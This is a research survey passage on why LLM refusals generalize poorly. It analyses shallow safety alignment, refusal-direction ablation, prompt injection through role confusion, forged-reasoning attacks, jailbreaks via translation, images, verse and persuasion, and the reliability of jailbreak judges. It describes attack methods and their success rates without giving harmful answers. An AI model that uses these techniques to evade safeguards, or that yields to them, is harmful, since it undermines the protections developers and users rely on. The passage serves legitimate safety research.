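Studying how models produce refusals can test more directly whether refusal depends on narrow features of the training data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found one such feature, the opening words of the reply. They compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety tuning on 330 harmful instructions. The tuned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the untuned Llama 2's replies with similar words and let it continue, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its replies.

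To see whether safety tuning had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and measured, at each position k,

D_KL(p_tuned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)).

Qi and colleagues compared the tuned and untuned models' predictions for each next token, given the request and the harmful answer so far. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model continued it much as the untuned one would have. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

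Training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning both encourage a model to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write demonstrations do not start to help with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes the beginning of a harmful answer, so the reward has little chance to penalize the rest. In the extreme case, the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of zero, but every later token would follow it with certainty. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, yet anyone who gets the model past the first token receives all of it.

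Shallow safety tuning is a kind of mismatched generalization. At each step, the model's input is the prompt and the reply so far, and safety-tuning data rarely include partial replies in which the model has begun to comply. A prompt, a chance variation in sampling or an opening supplied by the attacker can all produce this unfamiliar input. This may also explain the Base64 results, since an encoded reply can't open with the familiar words of a refusal.

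Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the missing examples. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the cases, the refusal came after the beginning of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour, and its score on a helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table shows the attack success rates.

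| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The attack that the new examples directly addressed almost stopped working, but the optimized string still worked about half as often as before. Shallow tuning therefore explains only part of the string's success.

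Later work suggests that a model often contains the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn and read the model's activations there, harmfulness becomes easier to detect as the answer gets longer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow tuning as a known property of current models. Its remedy is to have the model write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it answers. Training then changes the model most during the assessment and around the decision, so the model's safety no longer depends on the opening words of a refusal.

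### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Other researchers have looked in the activations for whatever triggers a refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, and took the difference,

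r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The researchers calculated a direction in the space of activations for each layer and several token positions, then kept the one, r, that most affected refusal while least affecting anything else. When they removed the part of every activation along r, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added r, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing r hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, which supports the premise that a model's abilities do not depend on its refusals.

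Arditi and colleagues also examined how one optimized string worked on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests activated the refusal direction strongly, even when followed by a random string of the same length. With the optimized string, the activation fell to about the level of harmless requests. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This test covered only one string and one model, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found that jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal direction.

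The claim that a single direction controls refusal now looks too simple. In the original study, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests once r was removed, but with only 22.6% when it also had its default system message. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found families of directions, any of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to those for refusals caused by a lack of ability or an unclear request. But changing the activations along any of the 11 directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Refusal therefore seems to have several parts that share a common core.

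None of this shows whether a jailbroken model has failed to recognize the harm, and Arditi and colleagues note that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests at the first position, but resembled other accepted requests at the second. The first position therefore reflected harmfulness, and the second the decision to refuse. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, where 1 would mean that the directions were the same.

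In the causal test, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself, because a push towards refusal would also produce "No". The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because a direction that causes it can't be just another refusal signal.

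Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. This makes the signal useful for detection. According to a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a detector based on it correctly classified 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

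An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found instead that jailbreaks substantially lowered the harmfulness signal itself in examples from Vicuna 13B. The study checked its harmfulness direction by showing that it made the model refuse harmless questions, but that test doesn't settle what the direction represents, because both of Zhao and colleagues' directions have the same effect.

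The effect on these signals also depends on the type of attack. *HARC* (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under three attacks. A role-play prompt suppressed refusal but left harmfulness intact. Prompts that an attacker model had repeatedly revised lowered the harmfulness signal while refusal stayed active, and requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed both. With the role-play and revised prompts, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, but too late to change it, as would be expected if safety tuning were shallow.

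If refusal depends on features of the training data, it can fail on unusual prompts in at least two ways. The model may represent the request as harmful but not refuse, or the unusual form may prevent the model from representing the request as harmful.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open-weight models with between three and eight billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations at the end of the prompt, to predict whether an attack would succeed. On kinds of attack included in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, where guessing would give 50%. When they left one of the ten most successful methods out of training and tested the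 probes on it, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe.

These probes found features that influence behaviour. When Kirch and colleagues used the best type of probe to push activations towards predicted success, the models' average rate of compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21.0% to 41.0%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 4.8%. But the features that predicted success for some attacks often failed to predict it for others. This is consistent with the work on refusal directions, since many kinds of prompt could keep the same refusal mechanism from activating.

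The attacks may share features even though the probes transfer poorly between them. Kirch and colleagues point out that their probes may have been unable to detect such features. A probe can also score badly on a new attack despite ranking its prompts in roughly the right order, because the threshold it learned on other attacks is wrong for this one.

### Mistaking who is speaking

Prompt injection needs a further explanation, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Applications tag each piece of text with its role, such as system message, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models often identify a text's role by how it sounds and rely too little on the tags.

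Ye and colleagues tested this with role probes. In normal conversations, tags and style go together, so a probe trained on conversations could learn either one. The researchers therefore put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of five kinds of tag. Only the tags differed, so a probe that could tell the roles apart must have learned the tags' effect on the model's activations. They then applied the probes to real conversations.

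In a short conversation about gardening, the probe for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. A larger test used 200 conversations and four open-weight models. When the users' messages were inside tool tags, as an indirect injection would be, the probes still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

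The degree of confusion predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the injected command the same and varied the text around it, for example by claiming that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the probe rated the command least like user text, and in 70% where it rated the command most like user text.

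Mismatched generalization may explain how this happens. If style and tags nearly always agree in the training data, a model can learn to rely on style and still do well in training. An injection is unusual because its style and tags disagree. The probe results come from open-weight models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the largest commercial models. They also show only that confusion correlates with success, and wording that makes a command sound like the user's could persuade the model in other ways too.

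Ye and colleagues also conclude that models resist known injections by memorizing attack patterns, not by tracking who is speaking. Their evidence does not fully support this. The probes show that style outweighs tags when the two conflict, but a model could still use both to decide whether to obey an instruction.

### Safety training that uses reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which could make refusal depend less on the features of the training data. A model can restate an encoded or disguised request in plain words, which turns an unusual prompt into a familiar one before the model decides whether to refuse. Developers can also train the model to check a request against written rules that apply whatever form the request takes.

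The models that Ye and colleagues attacked included o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, which all reason in this way. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, these models and two sizes of gpt-oss complied with no more than 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. GPT-4 did much worse against the attacks of 2023, though the tests were different. But the newer models were vulnerable to a new kind of attack, in which another language model wrote a passage that imitated the style of the target's reasoning and concluded that the target should comply. With this passage in the user's message, o4-mini and the gpt-oss models complied with more than 80% of the requests, and the GPT-5 models with between 17% and 52%.

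The models did not seem to evaluate the forged reasoning. Passages that gave an absurd reason for complying worked 60% of the time, nearly as often as those that gave a plausible one (63%). Rewriting the same arguments without the target model's characteristic style reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss, the probes gave the forged passages an average probability of 79% of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for its real reasoning.

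So reasoning probably extends refusal to more prompts, but it also makes refusal depend on the model's ability to recognize its own reasoning. These results don't show how much the reasoning itself helped, because the models differ in many other ways. A fair test would train the same model with and without reasoning about safety, then compare the two versions on kinds of prompts absent from both training sets.

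Developers can train newer models to resist forged reasoning, and some may already have done so. But Ye and colleagues warn that a model that can't distinguish forged reasoning from its own would have to rely less on all reasoning, including its own.

### A wrong goal or thin training data

The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that these failures are evidence of inner misalignment, in which a model trained with the right signal ends up pursuing a different objective. The essay considers only flagrant requests, such as those for nerve agents. No rater would have rewarded help with these, so the training signal was correct. Even jailbroken models seem able to recognize that such help is wrong, and their developers have strong reasons to prevent it. Yet changing the language, tense or file format of a request has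 often been enough to get an answer. The essay concludes that the models learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause harm, and presents this as evidence against alignment by default, the view that models will readily acquire good values because human writing is full of them.

The main alternative explanation is that the training data were not varied enough. If every example fits both the intended rule and a narrower one, a model that learns the narrower rule has made an ordinary generalization error, which more varied examples could correct. The essay argues that such an error does not explain a model that seems to know the rule and breaks it anyway. One reader objected that many jailbreaks deceive the model about the circumstances, and that someone who does harm because of a lie may still have good values. The same reader argued that other jailbreaks make the model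 play a different character, so the failure belongs to that character and not to the usual assistant. The author replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe.

Studies of models' internals partly support both sides. Zhao and colleagues found models that represented a request as harmful and still complied, as the essay claims. *HARC* and the work on role confusion found attacks in which the model misjudged how harmful the request was or who was speaking, which is closer to being deceived. Qi and colleagues achieved their improvement with 256 harmful requests, which supports thin training data as the explanation, at least for the weakness they targeted.

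On both readings, the training data allowed more than one rule, and the model learned a narrower one than its developers intended. The readings differ on whether to call this a goal. A model with a goal of its own would work towards the same result in many situations, but in a jailbreak the user chooses the result and the model only fails to refuse. Jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that models have goals of their own. They are good evidence that a model's ability to tell right from wrong does not automatically make it refuse reliably, which counts against the most optimistic form of alignment by default.

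### Whether jailbreaks can be ruled out

If thin data were the whole problem, enough examples might eventually solve it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue from statistics that safety tuning cannot rule out jailbreaks. They divide each prompt into a concept, which is what it asks about, and a query, which is how it asks. An attacker can change the query but not the concept. The argument then makes three main assumptions:

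- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, so changing the query changes only their probabilities.
- After safety tuning, the model still gives sensible answers, and harmful answers remain among the possible ones.
- By choosing a suitable query, the attacker can move the model's probabilities by up to a distance ε towards harmful answers.

A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. Su and colleagues consider the whole range of models that training might produce. They prove that the attacker can find a jailbreak with a probability of at least

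1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))),

where n is the number of possible answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The quantity a increases with the number of harmful answers and falls as the threshold p rises. The term γₛ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region that is safe by a margin of more than ε, compared with an even spread over all possible outputs. Harmful answers can take so many forms that they should greatly outnumber the safe ones, which brings Φ close to 1. The chance of a jailbreak is then close to 1 as well, unless γₛ is very large.

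But safety tuning is meant to make γₛ large. If Φ is 0.99 and γₛ is 10, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 90%. If γₛ rises to 100, the lower bound falls to zero and the formula guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues state that their result holds as long as training has not concentrated models in an extremely safe region. They consider such concentration unrealistic because developers can never write as many safe answers as there are harmful ones. Yet a trained model does not spread its probability evenly, and it can give nearly all of it to a few refusals.

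The result also gives little information about how rare or difficult jailbreaks can become. Its probability is taken over the models that training might produce, so it is not the share of prompts that would work on any one of them. The result assumes that the attacker can find the right query and does not count the attempts needed. At a threshold of p = one in a million, a prompt counts as a jailbreak even if the attacker must send it a million times, on average, to get one harmful answer.

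Su and colleagues' experiments show that training can lower the attack success rate. The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback normally pulls the model back towards what it would have said before this training. For harmful prompts, they changed the penalty to pull the model towards what the earlier model would say if the prompt also asked for an ethical response. In a variant of the method that needs no separate reward model, the average rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another.

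A reader commenting on the essay about jailbreaking and inner misalignment compared jailbreaks with passwords. Every password-protected system has an input that opens it, and the system is secure because that input is too hard to find. No theorem establishes how hard it is to find a jailbreak for a language model, so researchers have to estimate the difficulty by experiment.

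## Experiments that keep the request and change its form

In the basic experiment, researchers take a request that a model should refuse, change one feature of its form, such as the language or the number of messages, and compare how often the model complies with each version. The meaning stays the same, so the model should still refuse. If its refusals depended only on meaning, it would comply equally often with both versions. A difference therefore suggests that its refusals depend partly on form.

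Let L(x) be 1 if the model complies with request x and 0 if it does not, and let T(x) be the same request in its new form. Over n requests, the average effect of the change is

(1/n) × Σ [L(T(x)) − L(x)] = (b − c) / n,

where b is the number of requests that get an answer only in the new form and c the number that get one only in the old form. If b and c are both large, the average can be close to zero even though each form exposes failures that the other misses. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, therefore propose a stricter standard than equal averages. A safe response to a request in one form must guarantee a safe response to the same request in the other, so b and c must both be zero.

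### Languages, images and conversations

An early version of the experiment translated requests into rarely used languages. Broomfield and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Deng and colleagues and by Yong and colleagues, which found that safety training carried over poorly to languages with little text on the web. Deng and colleagues also found that translated requests worked more often in languages with less text.

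Small open-weight models released in 2024 still had this weakness. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three of them on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages, then translated the replies into English for WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals and harmful replies. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the requests and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that the results of attacks and defences varied substantially by language, and noted that researchers had tested most of these methods only in English.

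Broomfield and colleagues extended the comparison to images. They gave 500 harmful requests to six models as plain text, as one image of the words, and as several images that each showed some of the words. A GPT-4 model scored the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, which runs from 0 (a refusal or a failure to decode the prompt) to 1 (the most specific and harmful answer). They counted any score above 0 as a success. The table gives the success rates.

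| Model | Plain text | One picture | Several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

The same change of form made some models more likely to comply, but not others. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst with a single picture, while GPT-4o mini was safer with pictures than with text. GPT-4o complied with 24% of the written requests when they were translated into Welsh, compared with 10% in English, but both Gemini models complied with none in Welsh or Tamil.

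Broomfield and colleagues used another 4,136 requests and eight models to compare sending a request in one message with spreading the same text over several. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several. But of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in one. On GPT-4, spreading the text out raised the success rate from 42% to 48% when the answer had to be in a simple cipher, but lowered it from 58% to 4% when the answer had to be in Welsh. These requests also suggested how the answer should begin, so they combined an unusual form with some pressure to comply.

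If form causes the failures, putting the request in plain form should restore the refusals. Broomfield and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite each input as a plain English instruction and blocking the input if GPT-4o refused the rewritten version. On the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refused rose from 13% to 17%. Some of this improvement comes from giving the model two chances to refuse, but two independent chances would have cut the success rate only to about 19% (0.44 × 0.44), so the rewriting itself probably helped.

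### Altered inputs and language games

In *Playing the Fool*, Jeong, Bae and colleagues (2025) altered harmful images and text with ready-made transformations, some as simple as blending two pictures. They report high success rates against GPT-4 and o1, which had been hard to jailbreak with earlier attacks. The alterations made the models less certain whether an input was malicious, which points to a failure to recognize the harm, not only a failure to act on it.

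Language games disguise words by a fixed rule, as Pig Latin does. Attacks written in games that researchers invented succeeded 83% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% against GPT-4o mini and 93% against GPT-4o. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B to behave safely when users wrote in some of these games. The trained model still failed to identify harmful content in other games, so it had apparently learned to handle particular disguises rather than disguised content in general. Mismatched generalization predicts this failure, though the training result covers only one model and one family of disguises.

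### Verse

Models can read verse without a decoding rule, and pretraining data contain plenty of it. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) took the 1,200 requests in a public benchmark, which cover 12 kinds of harm, and had DeepSeek R1 turn each one into a poem. They sent each original request and its poem once to each of 25 models. Three open-weight language models judged the replies by majority vote. Five people checked a sample of 600 replies and agreed strongly with the judges. The table gives the average success rates by developer.

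| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The rate rose by between 25 and 45 percentage points for every kind of harm, but the change varied far more between developers than between kinds of harm. GPT-5's rate rose only from 1.1% to 6.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model whose rate fell when requests were in verse, from 2.3% to 0.6%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that some small models may not understand the poems, or may refuse anything that looks odd. Testing harmless poems would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that cannot understand verse would answer them badly, while an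 over-cautious one would refuse them.

The experiment compares the poems with the original prose but not with prose rewritten by the same model, so some of the rise may come from rewording alone. The size of that effect probably depends on the target model, since Addepalli and colleagues' simple paraphrases worked far more often on Mistral 7B than on GPT-4o.

Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, which worked 62% of the time on average. The researchers had curated this set and had no prose versions to compare it with, so the 62% is weaker evidence about the effect of verse than the smaller figure from the 1,200 pairs.

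Later work tested which features of a poem weaken refusal. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) varied the poetic devices and found that no single one was necessary or sufficient, but that several changes of style weakened refusal together. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) used 40 prompts in the style of folktales, which worked slightly more often than the poems. The tales also added a fictional frame and broke the task into parts, so their success is harder to attribute to style. Still, both results suggest that safety tuning covers many styles poorly, including verse.

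### Persuasion

A persuasive prompt can keep the request and change the social setting around it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles from the psychology of influence on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. The researchers asked the models for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and type of prompt, 126,000 in all. A language model rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

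| Principle | Control | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier request comes first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Average | 35.3% | 51.3% |

The rise appeared in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and was statistically significant in 19. The matched controls rule out many explanations based on length or tone. But the 126,000 conversations covered only six requests, each about a different substance, and Meincke and colleagues chose those six because the models neither always refused nor always complied. That left room for persuasion to work, so the average rise of 16 points may not hold for requests that models almost always refuse.

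The large effect of commitment also has more than one possible cause. In the published example, the control is a single question, while in the persuasive version the model first answers an easier question on the same subject. That answer could make the model more likely to answer the next question simply by adding related material to the conversation.

Persuasion also differs from the other changes because it is not strange. Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learn from human text how people respond to experts, favours and friends, and that training with human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. If so, persuasion works because it is familiar. A rise in compliance after a wording change therefore does not prove that the new wording was unusual.

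A related technique, door-in-the-face, has had mixed results on models released in 2026. A person makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the technique on nine models from three companies. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when the smaller request came alone. On OpenAI's and Google's frontier models and on Claude Haiku 4.5, the technique lowered compliance by 15.5 to 23.0 points. It also failed to carry over to refused requests from public benchmarks.

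Persuasion can therefore still change a 2026 model's behavior, but the direction of the change depends on the model. The figures for translation, images and language games come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and nearly all of those for verse come from 2025 models. These older figures are evidence about how refusal generalizes, but poor estimates of how often today's models fail.

### Whether the model received the same request

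These experiments depend on the request keeping its meaning in the new form and on the model understanding it. Broomfield and colleagues found that models properly understood only 44.8% of written instructions in Welsh and Tamil, and only 2.8% of instructions in pictures of text in those languages. So the low success rate of the Welsh and Tamil pictures, 8.6% compared with 22.4% for the English ones, is not evidence that the models are safe.

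Oddly, the success rate was also three times the share of instructions understood. Broomfield and colleagues counted a success if any of three runs scored above zero. That could explain the difference if the model's understanding varied from run to run and almost every request it understood worked. Otherwise, some of the successes must be replies to requests that the model had misread. The crude judge in Nguyen and colleagues' translation test made a similar error.

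Harmless requests in the same form are a useful check. If a model cannot carry them out, it probably does not understand the form. If it refuses them, its safety on harmful requests comes partly from refusing the form itself. When Broomfield and colleagues put 90 harmless requests into unusual image formats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the resulting prompts.

The new version may also ask for something milder. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable instructions as requests for explanations of the same topics, and 263 were no longer refused. The user would receive something different, so answering may be right. But if a rewriting model softened requests this way by accident, it would seem to have found an almost perfect jailbreak. Bisconti and colleagues checked that each poem stayed in the same category of harm and discarded under 1% of them, but a poem can pass that check and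 still ask for less detail than the original request.

Persuasion raises the same problem, because who is asking, and why, can properly affect how a model should respond. A claim to expertise therefore changes more than the style of a request. The matched controls show that the claim affects the model's response, but not how much of that effect is a mistake.

### Answers that comply but do not help

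*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failing to refuse, which breaks the developer's policy even if the answer is nonsense, from giving an answer that someone could use. Its evaluation method, SEAV, measures the second. SEAV splits a reply into steps, checks each step by searching the web, and works out which steps must come before others. It then scores from 0 to 1 how far a person could follow the whole procedure to the harmful goal, and counts a score above 0.25 as a successful jailbreak.

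Wu and colleagues compared SEAV with five other judges, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, in two tests. One of the judges, JADES, divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. The first test used 154 harmful-looking replies in which models had deliberately included mistakes. The second used 137 how-to procedures, each in its original order, in another valid order, and in an order that broke at least one dependency between steps. A good judge should change its verdict for the broken order but not for the other valid one.

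| Judge | Deliberately wrong answers accepted | Verdicts changed by a broken order | Verdicts changed by a valid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 57.8% | 71.9% | 26.6% |
| Language model with web search | 57.1% | 81.7% | 13.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 61.0% | 9.6% |

StrongREJECT accepted nearly every wrong answer, and its scores barely changed when the steps were in an impossible order. Broomfield and colleagues used the same rubric and counted any score above zero as a success. Their success rates therefore show how often models engaged with a harmful request, but not much about how useful the answers were.

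SEAV is also far from reliable. It accepted 42.2% of the answers that were meant to be wrong, although Wu and colleagues did not check that each one was wrong. With a different judge model and search service, that figure fell to 18.2%. Changing only the search service moved it by less than a percentage point, so most of the difference came from the judge model. On 262 replies that people had labelled as successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks, SEAV was right 91.6% of the time and StrongREJECT 92.0%. Fact-checking mainly helps with replies that are fluent but wrong, and may add little elsewhere.

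Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to multi-step replies labelled as successes in four existing datasets. It rejected 26 of 51 in one dataset, 17 of 49 in another and 15 of 68 in a third, but none of 77 in the fourth. Nobody has independently established whether SEAV or the original labels are right, but the disagreements are large enough to change the ranking of two attacks with similar published success rates.

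Changing a request's form to get past a model's refusals can also make the model's answers worse. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements of this "jailbreak tax", in which applying attacks to harmless tasks with known answers reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%.

The right standard depends on the purpose. When researchers test whether refusal extends to a new form, a wrong answer still counts as a failure because the model should have declined, but when they estimate how much an attacker gains, only a usable answer counts. Wu and colleagues accept that models should refuse some requests, such as those for sexual material involving children, whatever the quality of the answer.

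Judging errors can also distort the comparison between forms. If the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are the same for both forms, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula gives, for true success rates α_old and α_new, a measured difference of

(TPR − FPR) × (α_new − α_old),

so a judge that makes some errors but is better than chance makes the effect look smaller than it is. But unusual prompts often produce unusual replies, on which a judge may make more mistakes. Suppose that the true success rate is 2% in both forms and the judge recognizes 90% of real successes. If it wrongly accepts 2% of failures in the old form and 20% in the new one, it will report 3.8% and 21.4%. The apparent effect of 17.6 points would come entirely from the judge. For this reason, researchers need to check a judge against human labels separately for each form.

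### The best of many forms

Researchers often try many changes and report the one that worked best, so part of that change's lead over the others is luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 forms on 50 requests, and each form truly works 10% of the time. Each measured rate has a standard error of about four points, so the highest of the 20 will be around 18% on average, nearly twice the true rate. The tester can remove this bias by choosing the best form on one half of the requests and measuring its rate on the other half.

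A second practice is to count a request as broken if any form of it works. Wei and colleagues, for example, found that at least one method worked on Claude v1.3 for each of 32 requests. This measure is relevant in practice because an attacker can also try many forms. But repetition alone can produce harmful answers, so a fair comparison requires trying the original request the same number of times.

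The averages for verse and persuasion largely avoid both problems. Bisconti and colleagues sent each benchmark request once in prose and once in verse. Meincke and colleagues ran equal numbers of persuasive and control conversations and reported results for all seven principles.

### Old attacks that still work

Some models fail on prompts that are already public. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, by the safety research organization FAR.AI. The model blocked every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then reused a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked every time without modification and took about 15 minutes of effort.

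Two other attacks, one based on false claims of authority and one that supplied the beginning of the model's reply, each worked 99.6% of the time. Qi and colleagues described the weakness that the second attack targets, along with a partial remedy, in 2024. Struppek and colleagues do not report the number of requests or how the replies were judged, so small differences between these rates mean little, but the difference from the direct requests is too large for these omissions to matter. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so useless answers are unlikely to explain the high success rates.

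This result is little evidence of how well safety tuning extends to new attacks, because DeepSeek could have collected this old one and trained against it. The result looks like a failure to generalize, since the model refuses a plain request and answers the same request in another form, but outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek never trained against the attack or tried and failed. If DeepSeek never did, the prompt was well known to the public but still unusual for the model, because it was absent from the safety-tuning data.

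The remedy depends on whether the attack is already public or new. Replaying public attacks before each release would find the failures they cause with little effort, and a developer could then train on them or add a filter. Handling a new kind of attack requires a search, or training that generalizes beyond its own examples. For open-weight models, the fix has to come before release, because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

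Results for other developers' models suggest that such failures are avoidable. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted every attack it ran. It found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for either model at an estimated cost below $14,000. Its attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of breaking the four models differed more than a hundredfold. An average over many developers, such as the 43% for verse, can therefore combine models whose developers have fixed weaknesses to very different extents.

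## Attack success, diversity and coverage

FAR.AI found that two models resisted every attack it ran, but this result does not show how many kinds of attack it tried. Besides the success rate, which is how often a model fails, researchers report attack diversity and coverage. Attack diversity is how much the attacks differ from one another. Coverage is the share of a stated list of attack kinds, harms or situations that a test has reached.

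Attack success, diversity and coverage can rank the same testers differently. Suppose two testers each send a model 100 attacks. The first succeeds 60 times, always with a false claim of authority. The second succeeds 12 times, twice with each of six kinds of attack. The first tester has five times the success rate but has found only one weakness, while the second has found six. If the first tester made the same false claim in requests about 100 different subjects, the attacks would differ widely in meaning and might look diverse.

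A kind of attack can count as covered when the tester tries it, or only when it works. If a tester tries all six kinds and the model resists them all, coverage is complete if trying is enough, but zero if the attacks must work.

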